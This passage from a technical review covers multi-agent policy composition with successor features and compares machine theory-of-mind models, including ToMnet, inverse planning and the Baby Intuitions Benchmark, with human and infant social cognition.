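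With continuous movements, there were no competing methods to compare against, and the method's results were uneven. In Simple Push, the adversary's return was −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the expert, and the good agent's was −8.61, compared with −6.71. The correlation between inferred and true rewards was only 0.34 for the adversary. In Gems, the recovered policies earned 3.98, more than the experts' 3.34, which is better for the agents but makes the policies less faithful copies. If every episode ended with a gem, the recovered policies took the joint gem about 60% of the time and the experts about 47%.

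The last test used recordings of five pairs of mice that received a reward only if both went to the same reward zone. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The inferred rewards suggest that leaders cared mostly about their own location, while followers valued being near their partner. When the mice were a short distance apart, followers valued closeness more than leaders did ($P=0.026$).

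It is unclear whether the followers liked company or only the reward it brought. The inferred reward was a sum of separate terms for the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. Such a sum cannot make a place valuable only when both mice are there, which was the actual condition for a reward. A high value for closeness could be the model's best approximation of that condition.

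### When each agent picks its own policy

GPI never does worse than any of the policies it draws on, but the proof assumes a single agent choosing under fixed transitions. Suppose two joint gems, one red and one blue, give a reward only if both agents go to the same one. The first agent values the red gem at 6 and the blue one at 5, and the second agent has the opposite preferences. Both know two conventions, "both go to red" and "both go to blue". The first agent forecasts 6 for red and 5 for blue, so under GPI it goes to red. The second agent goes to blue for the same reason. Both get nothing, although each forecast was correct for its own convention and either convention would have given them a total of 11.

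Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, proved that a team can also fall below its best stored policy when each agent's rewards depend only on its own actions and the best joint action is unique in every state. Their example has two stages, in each of which both agents choose action 0 or 1. The first choices determine which payoffs apply in the second stage:

| Stage | Agent 1: action 0 | Action 1 | Agent 2: action 0 | Action 1 |
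|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second, after equal choices | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second, after different choices | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the best stored policy, agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays 1, and then both play 0. This earns $33+94+101+59=287$. Agent 1 forecasts its highest return, 134, from playing 0, assuming that agent 2 plays 1 as usual. Agent 2 also forecasts its highest return, 175, from playing 0, since matching choices would bring it 119 in the second stage. Both therefore play 0, and the team earns 268. Agent 1 receives only 93 of the 134 it expected, because agent 2 switched.

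In this example, the team does worse than its best stored policy but not worse than the other, which earns only 213. Zhao and Li nevertheless describe the result as strictly worse than every stored policy. A central planner using the same two policies would have earned 321, the maximum, but it would have had to compare all joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with team size.

Agents can safely choose separately if two conditions hold. The best joint action must consist of the actions each agent would pick on its own, and each agent's forecasts must stay correct after its teammates switch policies. The example with two gems violates the first condition, and Zhao and Li's example violates only the second. Both conditions hold for agents that neither get in each other's way nor share rewards, but cars at a junction can get in each other's way.

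*Synchronised composition* avoids the problem by having the whole team switch to the same stored policy together. If the forecasts of that policy's value are correct, the result is never worse than any stored policy. However, the team can then do only what it has practised together, so it can't serve a new combination of individual goals.

### A remedy that learns to combine policies

Zhao and Li's method, MA-USFA, uses two networks. The first, a universal network, predicts each agent's successor features and takes the teammates' preferences as an additional input, so the forecast changes when a teammate gets a new goal. The second takes all the agents' forecasts as input and picks a stored policy for each agent. It initially makes the same choices as separate GPI, then learns corrections from the team's rewards. Both networks are trained in advance on a range of goals and need no further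 training when the goals change.

They tested it on a 5×5 grid where agents collect rewards from resources and pay a penalty when another agent blocks them. The table gives the team's return for two agents that want the same region, depending on how likely a conflict over a cell is to block one of them:

| Chance of blocking | Synchronised | Separate GPI | MA-USFA | Retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
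| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

With five agents and blocking certain to occur, separate GPI's score fell to −37.0, while the synchronised team earned 47.3 and MA-USFA earned 66.3. But when two agents had different target regions, separate GPI earned about 38 and the synchronised team about 23.

The drop in the third column has two causes that the experiment doesn't separate. The forecasts became outdated when teammates switched, and the features left out collisions. Neither fixed rule could therefore account for the collision penalty, but the second network in MA-USFA learned from rewards that included it. Leaving out collisions can also hurt the synchronised team. When Zhao and Li added a policy that sent both agents to the contested spot, the synchronised team chose it and earned 7.1, although the store still held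 a policy worth 31.2.

MA-USFA does not always match the better fixed rule either. In a second set of tests with the same four stored policies and a 50% chance of blocking, it earned 28.3 while the synchronised team earned 31.3. Zhao and Li also report that it did better than both fixed rules in a simulation of 196 traffic signals in Manhattan.

### Teams and opponents

Other work with successor features deals with the same dependence while a team is still learning. In *UneVEn*, the team's successor features are a sum of one term per agent,

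$$\psi_{\text{tot}}=\sum_{i}\psi^{i}(\tau^{i},a^{i},z^{i}),$$

where $\tau^i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done, and $z^i$ is the code of the task it is pursuing. Because the terms are separate, each agent can maximise its own term, and together they find the maximum of the sum without comparing joint actions. The sum leaves out any effect of one agent's task on another agent's term, though, so it relies on the kind of separation that fails in Zhao and Li's example.

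The training method addresses a trap that resembles the problem with the joint gem. Two agents stand next to their prey. If both choose "catch", the team gains $r$, but if only one does, it loses $p$. Suppose the second agent catches with probability $q$. The first agent's average result is $qr-(1-q)p$ if it catches and $-qp$ if it moves away, so leaving aside future rewards, catching looks worse whenever

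$$r<p\left(\frac{1}{q}-2\right).$$

With three equally likely actions, $q=1/3$, and the agents learn to avoid the catch if the penalty exceeds the reward. As they catch less often, $q$ falls, which makes the catch even harder to learn. But once $q$ is above one half, no penalty is large enough to deter them. UneVEn's related tasks include some with smaller penalties. The agents solve these first and use the solutions to choose actions during exploration. This raises $q$ until the agents can learn the original task.

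Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used successor features to work out how much each agent contributes to the team. Their method, DISSC, learns a filter $\beta$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, and subtracts the part of the value that it attributes to the others:

$$V_i=V_{\text{team}}-\left(\psi\odot(1-\beta)\right)^{\top}w,$$

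where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The filter is trained so that $V_i$ responds strongly to the agent's own actions and weakly to everyone else's. In StarCraft battles, agents mostly filtered out enemies that were far away from them. DISSC was no better than its competitors on the easy maps, but it was the only method that learned to win on the two maps with the most varied and most numerous units. It makes a teammate's behaviour less disruptive to learning and does not predict what any particular teammate will do.

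For opponents who take turns, Amatya, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games*, replaced the expectation about the other agent with the worst case:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\min_b\,\min_i\,\psi^{\Pi_i}(s,a,b)^{\top}w.$$

Here $b$ is the opponent's reply and $\Pi_i$ is a stored pair of policies, one for each player. This rule takes the minimum over stored policies, whereas ordinary GPI takes the maximum. The theorem shows only that the new policy is no worse than the worst stored one, apart from estimation errors, although the paper describes it as no worse than any stored one. Adding a bad pair of policies to the store can therefore weaken the guarantee, which can't happen with ordinary GPI.

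Amatya and colleagues tested the rule in a chase on a 5×5 grid, where an evader had to reach an exit before a pursuer caught it. After the exit was moved slightly, the rule's value estimates were off by 0.07 before any new practice, compared with 0.54 for a learner starting from scratch. When the exit was moved further, the errors were 0.62 and 0.87, and the advantage didn't last. After 2,000 episodes, the rule's error was still 0.45, while a method that reuses old policies at random intervals had reduced its error to 0.18. Both players used the same algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pessimistic assumption reduces performance against an opponent that makes mistakes.

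### Partners that learn

Suppose two agents play many rounds of the game with private gems and a single joint gem, with a discount of 0.9 per round. The partner has always taken its private gem, so a forecast based on this record puts the probability that it will go for the joint gem at 0. The ego agent therefore keeps taking its own private gem, which is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$ over all rounds. But if the partner copies whatever the ego agent did in the previous round, going for the joint gem every round earns nothing in the first round and 6 in each later one, which is worth $0.9\times6/(1-0.9)=54$. The record was accurate, but it didn't include the partner's response to this choice because the ego agent had never gone for the joint gem.

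If the state includes the ego agent's previous choice, the partner's policy is fixed again and ordinary successor features can forecast what the partner will do. In principle, adding the full history to the state makes this work for any partner, even one that learns, because what a learner does next depends on what has happened so far. But long histories almost never repeat, so an observer can't learn a separate forecast for each one and needs some idea in advance of how partners behave.

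*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* supplies that idea by sorting partners into a few types. It starts from the observation that agents trained together develop private conventions. In one toy game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of the letters A to D, and Bob has to guess the number. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores -1, and either player can pass for 0. One pair may use A, B, C and D for 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another swaps B and C. Each pair scores 1 per round, but if Bob from the first pair plays with Alice from the second, he guesses right half the time and they score 0 on average.

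The method measures how similar two pairs of agents are by swapping their partners and dividing the score after the swap by the score with their original partners. It then groups similar agents. For each group, it trains a specialist policy and a network that predicts a partner's intentions. It also trains a general network that predicts intentions across all the groups. When the ego agent is paired with an unfamiliar partner, it starts with a random specialist. It then switches to the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have so far been closest to the general network's.

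In six of seven Overcooked kitchens, the ego agent did at least as well as a single policy trained with all partners. It did so in all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. In the most difficult kitchen, its advantage grew with the number of training partners. Recognising intentions seems to have contributed little in itself, since networks that predicted six basic actions worked almost as well as networks that predicted 44 intentions.

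The test partners were new individuals, but they had finished training before the game began. The ego agent therefore has to work out what kind of partner it has, which would be enough for the signalling game. With the partner that copies its last choice, the ego agent's own behaviour would change the partner's, and the agent has no way of anticipating this.

### Predicting an agent that predicts you

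If the partner also forecasts what the ego agent will do, the partner's behaviour depends on that forecast, which depends on what it thinks the ego agent expects, and so on. Level-k reasoning stops this chain after a few steps, as people also seem to do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead look for beliefs that remain consistent however far the chain goes. They point out that some earlier methods estimate how an agent's actions will influence another agent's learning, but often assume that the other agent isn't doing the same.

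Their approach is Bayesian. An agent assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses about its world, and a hypothesis can include other agents and how they learn. Suppose the ego agent in the gem game thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner will always take the private gem and a 10% chance that its partner will copy the ego agent. Trying the joint gem twice, and giving up if the partner hasn't come by then, is worth $0.9\times8.1+0.1\times54\approx12.7$. Staying with the private gem is worth only 10, so the agent has a reason to find out how its partner will change.

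A classic theorem states that such an agent's forecasts converge to the truth, even in a non-stationary world, if the agent gives the true world a probability above zero. This condition is called a *grain of truth*, and it is hard to meet when the other agent is Bayesian too. The first agent's hypotheses must include the second agent's policy. Adding that policy changes the first agent's beliefs and may change its own best policy, which the second agent must then add to its hypotheses. That may change the second agent's policy, so the first agent's hypotheses may be incomplete again.

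Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a set of hypotheses that contains the agents that reason with it. Their agents also predict their own actions as part of the world, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do. Agent $i$'s belief about the other agents' actions may therefore depend on its own action, as in $\mu_i(a_{-i}\mid s,a_i)$, whereas Zhang and colleagues' belief $\mu_i(a_{-i}\mid s)$ does not.

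The difference matters when two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent with a fixed belief about what its copy will do defects, but one that expects its copy to make the same choice cooperates, because it compares only the two outcomes in which they act alike. Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating is rational here, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for agents that are part of the world they predict.

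These results describe an ideal predictor that assigns some weight to every computable world, and more to simpler ones. No real computer can do this exactly. The predictor forecasts whole histories of observations and actions, which one could use to calculate the successor features of any agent in the scene, including one that is still learning.

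## Comparison with human social cognition

Rabinowitz and colleagues checked ToMnet's forecasts against what simulated agents did. They did not ask people to watch the same mazes, so their results can't show whether ToMnet predicts as well as a human observer or makes similar mistakes. Psychologists have mostly explained people's predictions by a method that stores no forecasts.

### Inverse planning

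*Inverse planning* treats behaviour as the result of a plan and infers the beliefs and desires that would make the plan sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as a model of how people understand actions. Early versions assumed that the observed agent knows the true state of the world. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues removed that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

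Their main example is a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he walked past the Korean truck because he expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

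For a single action, the model computes

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\propto\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P\mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S).$$

$S$ is the situation, $P$ is what the agent perceives, $D$ is its desires, and $B$ is its beliefs before ($B_0$) and after ($B_1$) perceiving. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, the chance of seeing $P$ from where the agent stands, the agent's belief update, and the chance that a planner with these beliefs and desires would take action $A$. The last factor is a softmax over expected utilities, with a small penalty for every step.

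Suppose an agent in cell 3 of the corridor can't see either end, and 85% of the time it steps towards where it thinks the thing it wants is. The observer thinks the agent is equally likely to want food or water, and that there is a 10% chance it has the two locations swapped. After one step left, the probability that the agent wants food rises to 78%, while the probability of a false belief stays at 10%. But if the observer already knows that the agent wants water, the same step raises the probability of a false belief from 10% to 39%. The model infers beliefs and desires together because what the observer can learn about an agent's beliefs from a step depends on what it knows about the agent's desires.

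Baker and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 16 adults on 73 scenarios. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the agent knew where all the trucks were had correlations of 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A version that left out the effort of walking did about as badly.

A set of simple movement cues, such as whether the agent moved towards a truck, did as well as the full model on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77. This is some support for observers that learn associations instead of inverting plans. However, the cues reached only 0.62 on desires, and the researchers had to fit ten weights to people's answers. Their second experiment required 48 new weights, and the cues again did much worse than the full model.

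### What if the shop is closed?

If the student learns that the Korean truck has closed for the day and that the Lebanese truck is again in the far spot, an observer that uses inverse planning removes the Korean truck from the options and plans again with the desires it has already inferred. It predicts that he will walk to the Lebanese truck, provided that lunch there is worth the walk. It doesn't need to have seen him, or anyone else, deal with a closed truck.

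An observer's stored successor features predict the student's usual walk, which ends at the Korean truck. If the student has never eaten at the Lebanese truck, the entry for that truck is zero. As with any change of goal, the old forecast is out of date until the observer sees the new behaviour. A universal network like Borsa and colleagues' can do better by switching to the code for someone who doesn't want Korean food, and ToMnet can do better if its training data included people who found their favourite truck closed. Both depend on training on similar cases.

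Inverse planning can predict a person's second choice only if past behaviour gives some evidence about it. The student's detour revealed his full ranking, but if he had gone straight to the Korean truck, the observer would know little about how he ranks the other two.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to write the model, as Baker and colleagues did when they specified the possible worlds, the agent's field of view, the costs and the desires by hand. Exact planning under partial observability is also intractable in general, although good approximations exist for some large problems. Baker and colleagues suggest that neural networks could learn to answer routine questions quickly and approximately. An observer could then use stored forecasts in ordinary conditions and plan from scratch when something changes.

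### A benchmark built from infant experiments

The closed-shop question appears in a simple form in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) built from experiments in developmental psychology. In its animations, plain shapes move around a grid. It has five sets of tasks:

- *Preference:* an agent that kept going to one of two objects should still go to it after the objects trade places.
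- *Multi-agent:* one agent's preference says nothing about what a new agent will want.
- *Inaccessible goal:* an agent may go to its less preferred object if barriers surround the favourite.
- *Instrumental action:* an agent that fetched a key to open a barrier shouldn't fetch it when the barrier is no longer in the way.
- *Efficiency:* an agent that walked round an obstacle should take the direct route once the obstacle is gone. An agent that always took detours for no reason may keep doing so.

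The observer watches eight familiarisation trials and then a test trial with either a more plausible or a less plausible ending. It passes if the less plausible ending surprises it more, so guessing gives 50%. For neural networks, Gandhi and colleagues measured surprise by the largest prediction error at any step. The less plausible ending usually looks more like the familiarisation trials, so observers that only match appearances tend to fail.

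The researchers tested three networks that compute a character embedding from the eight trials, as ToMnet does. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predict the agent's next movement, and Video-RNN predicts the next frame of the video. The two RNNs process each trial in order, whereas BC-MLP encodes its steps separately and averages them. All three trained only on plausible endings, in tasks that taught the necessary skills separately. For example, some tasks showed agents choosing consistently between two objects right next to them, and others showed agents walking a long way to a single object, but none showed an agent walking a long way to one of two objects.

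Three later systems have tried to do better. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used inverse planning. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of a video to relate to one another. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, introduced IRENE, which turns each frame into a graph of objects and their spatial relations. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each system judged correctly:

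| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental action | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |
| Efficiency | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
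| Efficiency: inefficient agents only | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |

BC-MLP scored below chance on preference because the favourite object had always been in roughly the same place, and the network learned the place instead of the object. The two RNNs mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object.

The scores of 74 to 82% for inaccessible goals are weaker evidence of reasoning about preferences than they seem. Both endings show the agent going to its less preferred object, and they differ only in whether barriers surround the preferred one. A network that has learned that agents go to objects they can reach will rate the ending with barriers as less surprising, even if it has learned nothing about preferences. Video-RNN still often predicted that the agent would go to the walled-in object.

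None of these networks predicts successor features, so the benchmark tests how ToMnet summarises an agent but not its long-range forecasts. Adding successor features alone wouldn't solve the preference task, because stored forecasts go out of date when the objects swap places. The observer needs a network that computes the forecast from the new layout, and these results show that such a network can easily learn the wrong thing from the old layout.

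### Which gaps have closed

The Bayesian model comes close to a perfect score on every task. It gives each agent $n$ a list of preferences $\theta_n$ over objects and an efficiency $\beta_n$, and updates both after each trial. If it starts with equal weights of 1 for two objects, then after eight trips to the blue one it assigns a probability of $(8+1)/(8+2)=90\%$ to another. For a new agent, the probability starts again at 50%, as the multi-agent task requires. The model makes the closed-shop inference by removing an object that is out of reach from the list and rescaling the rest. If the preferences are 70%, 20% and 10%, removing the favourite leaves 67% and 33%.

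Bortoletto and colleagues left this model out of their comparison because, they argued, it makes strong assumptions and scores plausibility in its own way. It combines three measures of surprise, using classifiers tuned on synthetic data that resemble the test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the model's main limitation is the work needed to design it. The model also received the positions of agents and objects directly, although a variant that extracted them from 3D scenes did about as well. The result shows that the right assumptions are enough to solve the tasks, but it doesn't show how an observer could learn them.

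Among the neural networks, the video transformer has closed much of the gap on preference but is at chance when a new agent appears. IRENE has closed part of the gap on multi-agent tasks and inefficient agents but is at chance on preference. Oddly, IRENE can link a preference to a particular agent yet fails the simpler preference task. One possible reason is that the objects move during the multi-agent familiarisation trials, so a model can't use an object's location as a substitute for its identity, as it can in the preference task.

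A model can also score well by repeating patterns from its training data. Hein and Diepold found that, in the instrumental task, the video transformer usually predicted that the key would vanish on the first step, even when the agent was far from it. In training, the key had always been right beside the agent. When a new agent appeared, the transformer sometimes drew the old one in its place.

### Infants on the same test

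In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed a selection of the videos to 11-month-olds over video calls and measured how long they looked at each ending, as a sign of surprise. The first experiment had two tasks with 24 infants each, and the second had six tasks with 47 to 49 infants each.

In both experiments, the infants looked longer at the implausible ending in two of the six tasks. They expected an agent to go to its usual object rather than its usual place, and they expected an efficient agent to stay efficient. The other four tasks showed no significant difference. The networks also expected efficiency, more strongly than the infants did, so the clearest difference between infants and networks is on preference. The evidence on preference is modest, with $P=0.040$ in the first experiment and $P=0.049$ in the second.

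The researchers also report that infants, unlike the networks, expect efficiency from agents that used to take pointless detours. This is less certain because, in that task alone, the infants showed no significant difference between the endings ($P=0.12$). The conclusion relies on their behaving no differently from infants who had watched an efficient agent.

The overall distance between infants and networks was 0.30 for Video-RNN, 0.32 for BC-RNN and 0.49 for BC-MLP. A baseline that is never surprised was closer to the infants, at 0.14. The measure favours an observer with no expectations because infants' responses differed so little between endings on most tasks.

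The Bayesian model's near-perfect scores do not resemble those of the infants who took the benchmark. The benchmark's correct answers come from earlier experiments with infants of various ages, often with live actors or familiar tools. The infants who took the benchmark may have failed the key task because they had never handled such a key. Hein and Diepold point out that their network's low score for inefficient agents is closer to what the infants did.

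Baker and colleagues' comparison with adults is more informative about human reasoning, because the model had to match people's graded judgements in each scenario. *AGENT*, a benchmark from the same year as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, also has adult ratings, but its training and test scenes differ less from each other, and it doesn't test inaccessible goals or multiple agents.

### Do people use stored forecasts themselves?

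The best evidence that people store forecasts of future states concerns their own choices. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) taught people sequences of states that led to rewards. They then changed either the rewards or the transitions near the end of the sequences, and asked people to choose a starting point again. People adjusted better to new rewards than to new transitions, as one would expect if they stored such forecasts. But they also adjusted somewhat to new transitions, which stored forecasts alone can't explain, so they probably combine the forecasts with some planning.

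*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports that people's expectations about others take into account whether someone is likely to be acting out of habit or following a plan. For example, someone who always drives the same way to work may start along the usual route even on a day when it is closed. An observer who predicts this assumes the driver has a stored routine. But the observer may still reach the prediction by reasoning about how habits work, without using a stored forecast such as successor features.

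People also seem to store something like a successor representation of social networks. Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall (2023), in *Abstract cognitive maps of social network structure aid adaptive inference*, found that people use observations of who is friends with whom to form expectations about friends of friends. A successor representation of space similarly links a location to others several steps away. But people's expectations here are about relationships, not any particular person's goals or policy.

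A direct test could adapt the experiment on people's own choices. Participants would watch someone walk through a building many times, then learn that a door near the end of the route now leads elsewhere and that the person knows this. They would then predict the person's first turn. If participants rely on stored forecasts, they should adjust less well to the changed door than to news that the person now likes a different room. Even this test would need care, since participants could imagine themselves in the person's place and use forecasts of their own behaviour.

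### Training data and unfamiliar agents

The benchmark's training set has 28,000 episodes of nine trials each. Gandhi and colleagues trained on 80% of them, or about 200,000 short videos. Infants saw eight videos before each test.

This overstates the difference, because an 11-month-old has been watching people for 11 months and may have been born with some expectations about agents. Gandhi and colleagues describe the training set as a generous substitute for the brief familiarisation that infants get in the laboratory, and they allow models to learn from other data too. The networks also need little data about each new agent. The video transformer scored almost the same on preference with one familiarisation trial as with eight. The networks need many examples to learn how agents behave in general, and the Bayesian model avoids most of this learning only because its designers supplied that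 knowledge.

Training a model on more examples of familiar kinds of agent doesn't necessarily help it with unfamiliar kinds. The video transformer was trained on episodes without inefficient agents, and it treated inefficient agents like efficient ones. Its early layers responded differently to the two, but the difference had almost disappeared by the last layers. ToMnet had the same problem with unfamiliar random agents.

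Inverse planning is more flexible here, but it still works only if its hypotheses include the right kind of agent. The Bayesian model explains detours by a low efficiency $\beta_n$, which makes the agent's movements more random. This is enough for the benchmark, where the observer only has to be less surprised by another detour, but the model wouldn't predict that an agent will take the same detour again. Baker and colleagues left out five of their 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved as the agents in them did.

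People have a similar bias. Baker and colleagues suggest that we assume others are more rational than they are, which would explain why demonstrations of irrational choices are so striking. An observer that copies human judgements would also copy this mistake, so matching human judgements is a different aim from accurately predicting what people will do.

### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) adds tests of belief, which the Baby Intuitions Benchmark lacks. An agent learns that its goal object is in one of two rooms, and another agent then moves the object to the other room. The first agent should search the old room if it was away during the move, and the new room if it saw the move. An observer that always predicts the old room will fail half of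 these tasks. But a rule that ignores any change made while the agent was away would pass both versions, so the new tasks don't settle what ToMnet's success showed.

Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next frame of these videos. It did better than the ToMnet-like networks on the preference and inaccessible-goal tasks in the older benchmark. They judge its performance sub-optimal on the new tasks as a whole, which also cover helping, hindering and social affiliation.

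People can also reason about what one person thinks another believes. Children can usually do this by six or seven, a year or two after they pass the simpler test. ToMnet does not represent these nested beliefs, and neither does Baker and colleagues' model, which assumes the student plans without considering anyone else's mind.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, tested whether reasoning about nested beliefs needs separate training. They trained a small language model from scratch on written Sally-Anne stories with questions about what one character believes, then asked it what one character thinks another believes. It answered nearly all of the simpler questions correctly. With three containers to choose from, it answered 56% to 79% of the nested questions correctly, depending on the story's complexity, compared with 33% for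 guessing. With one more level of nesting, it answered 46% to 69% correctly. The largest model scored above 80% at both levels.

The network might have done this partly by ignoring the nesting. If Oliver and Jack have seen the same events, Oliver will expect Jack to look where Jack actually will. A network that predicts only where Jack will look will then be right without reasoning about nested beliefs.

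The network's scores on the most complex stories fit this explanation. With three containers, it got 56% of the singly nested questions right. If it had worked out a third of the answers and picked containers at random for the rest, adding a fourth container should have reduced its score to about 50%, but the score stayed at about 56%. This suggests that its wrong answers weren't random. Stories in which the nested and simple questions always have different answers would be a better test.

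When agents try to anticipate each other, nested beliefs matter for forecasting their movement. If one driver slows down because she thinks another hasn't seen her, the forecast depends on her belief about his belief. An observer can learn this pattern by watching many similar junctions, but in an unfamiliar situation it would have to represent both beliefs.

### Communication and language models

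People often learn that a shop is closed because someone tells them. A phone call can change the student's route before anything visible changes, and an observer that sees only positions won't notice until he turns round. ToMnet had no input for messages, and its agents sent none. A designer could add messages to the recorded state, and the observer could learn which ones usually come before a change of route. This would work for a small set of signals, but not for sentences the observer has never encountered. Inverse planning doesn't yet solve this problem either. Baker and colleagues leave open whether their approach can cover beliefs that people express in language, such as what Harold believes about how beautiful Julie wants him to think she is.

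Language models approach theory of mind differently, since they can read a description of a scene and answer questions about it. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such models' successes did not hold up when researchers varied classic tests, but those models are now several generations old. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares vision-language models, which also accept images, with children on a set of cognitive tasks. Scores on written stories are hard to compare with ToMnet's because the writer has already picked out the important facts, such as that Sally was away when the marble moved. An observer of movement, such as ToMnet, has to find these facts itself. ROTE combines the two approaches by asking a language model to write programs that explain an agent's movements.

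### Seeing only part of the scene

ToMnet received the whole map as input, but people rarely have such a complete view. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 176 participants the path of an agent looking for food at three carts, one each in the north, west and east of a building. Participants could not see the carts and had to work out which was A, which was B and which was C. The agent preferred A to B and B to C, and A and B could be closed.

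In one case, he sees the north cart, goes on to look at the west cart, then returns to eat at the north one. Nearly everyone concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. He would have stayed in the north if A had been there and open. If C had been in the west, he would have gone on to the east to look for something better. Turning back makes sense only if he found A in the west but closed, which left B as the best option.

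The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91 across all the paths. The correlation was 0.63 for the version that assumed the agent knew where everything was, and 0.61 for the movement cues. In this experiment, people used the agent's behaviour to learn about the world as well as about the agent.

An observer like ToMnet could in principle do the same, using its stored forecasts as evidence about hidden objects. It could calculate how likely the agent's steps would be under each of the 24 possible arrangements of carts and closures, and favour the arrangements that make those steps most likely. But its forecasts would have to be accurate for every arrangement, including those in which the agent searches in the wrong place first, and the number of arrangements grows quickly with the number of things the observer can't see.
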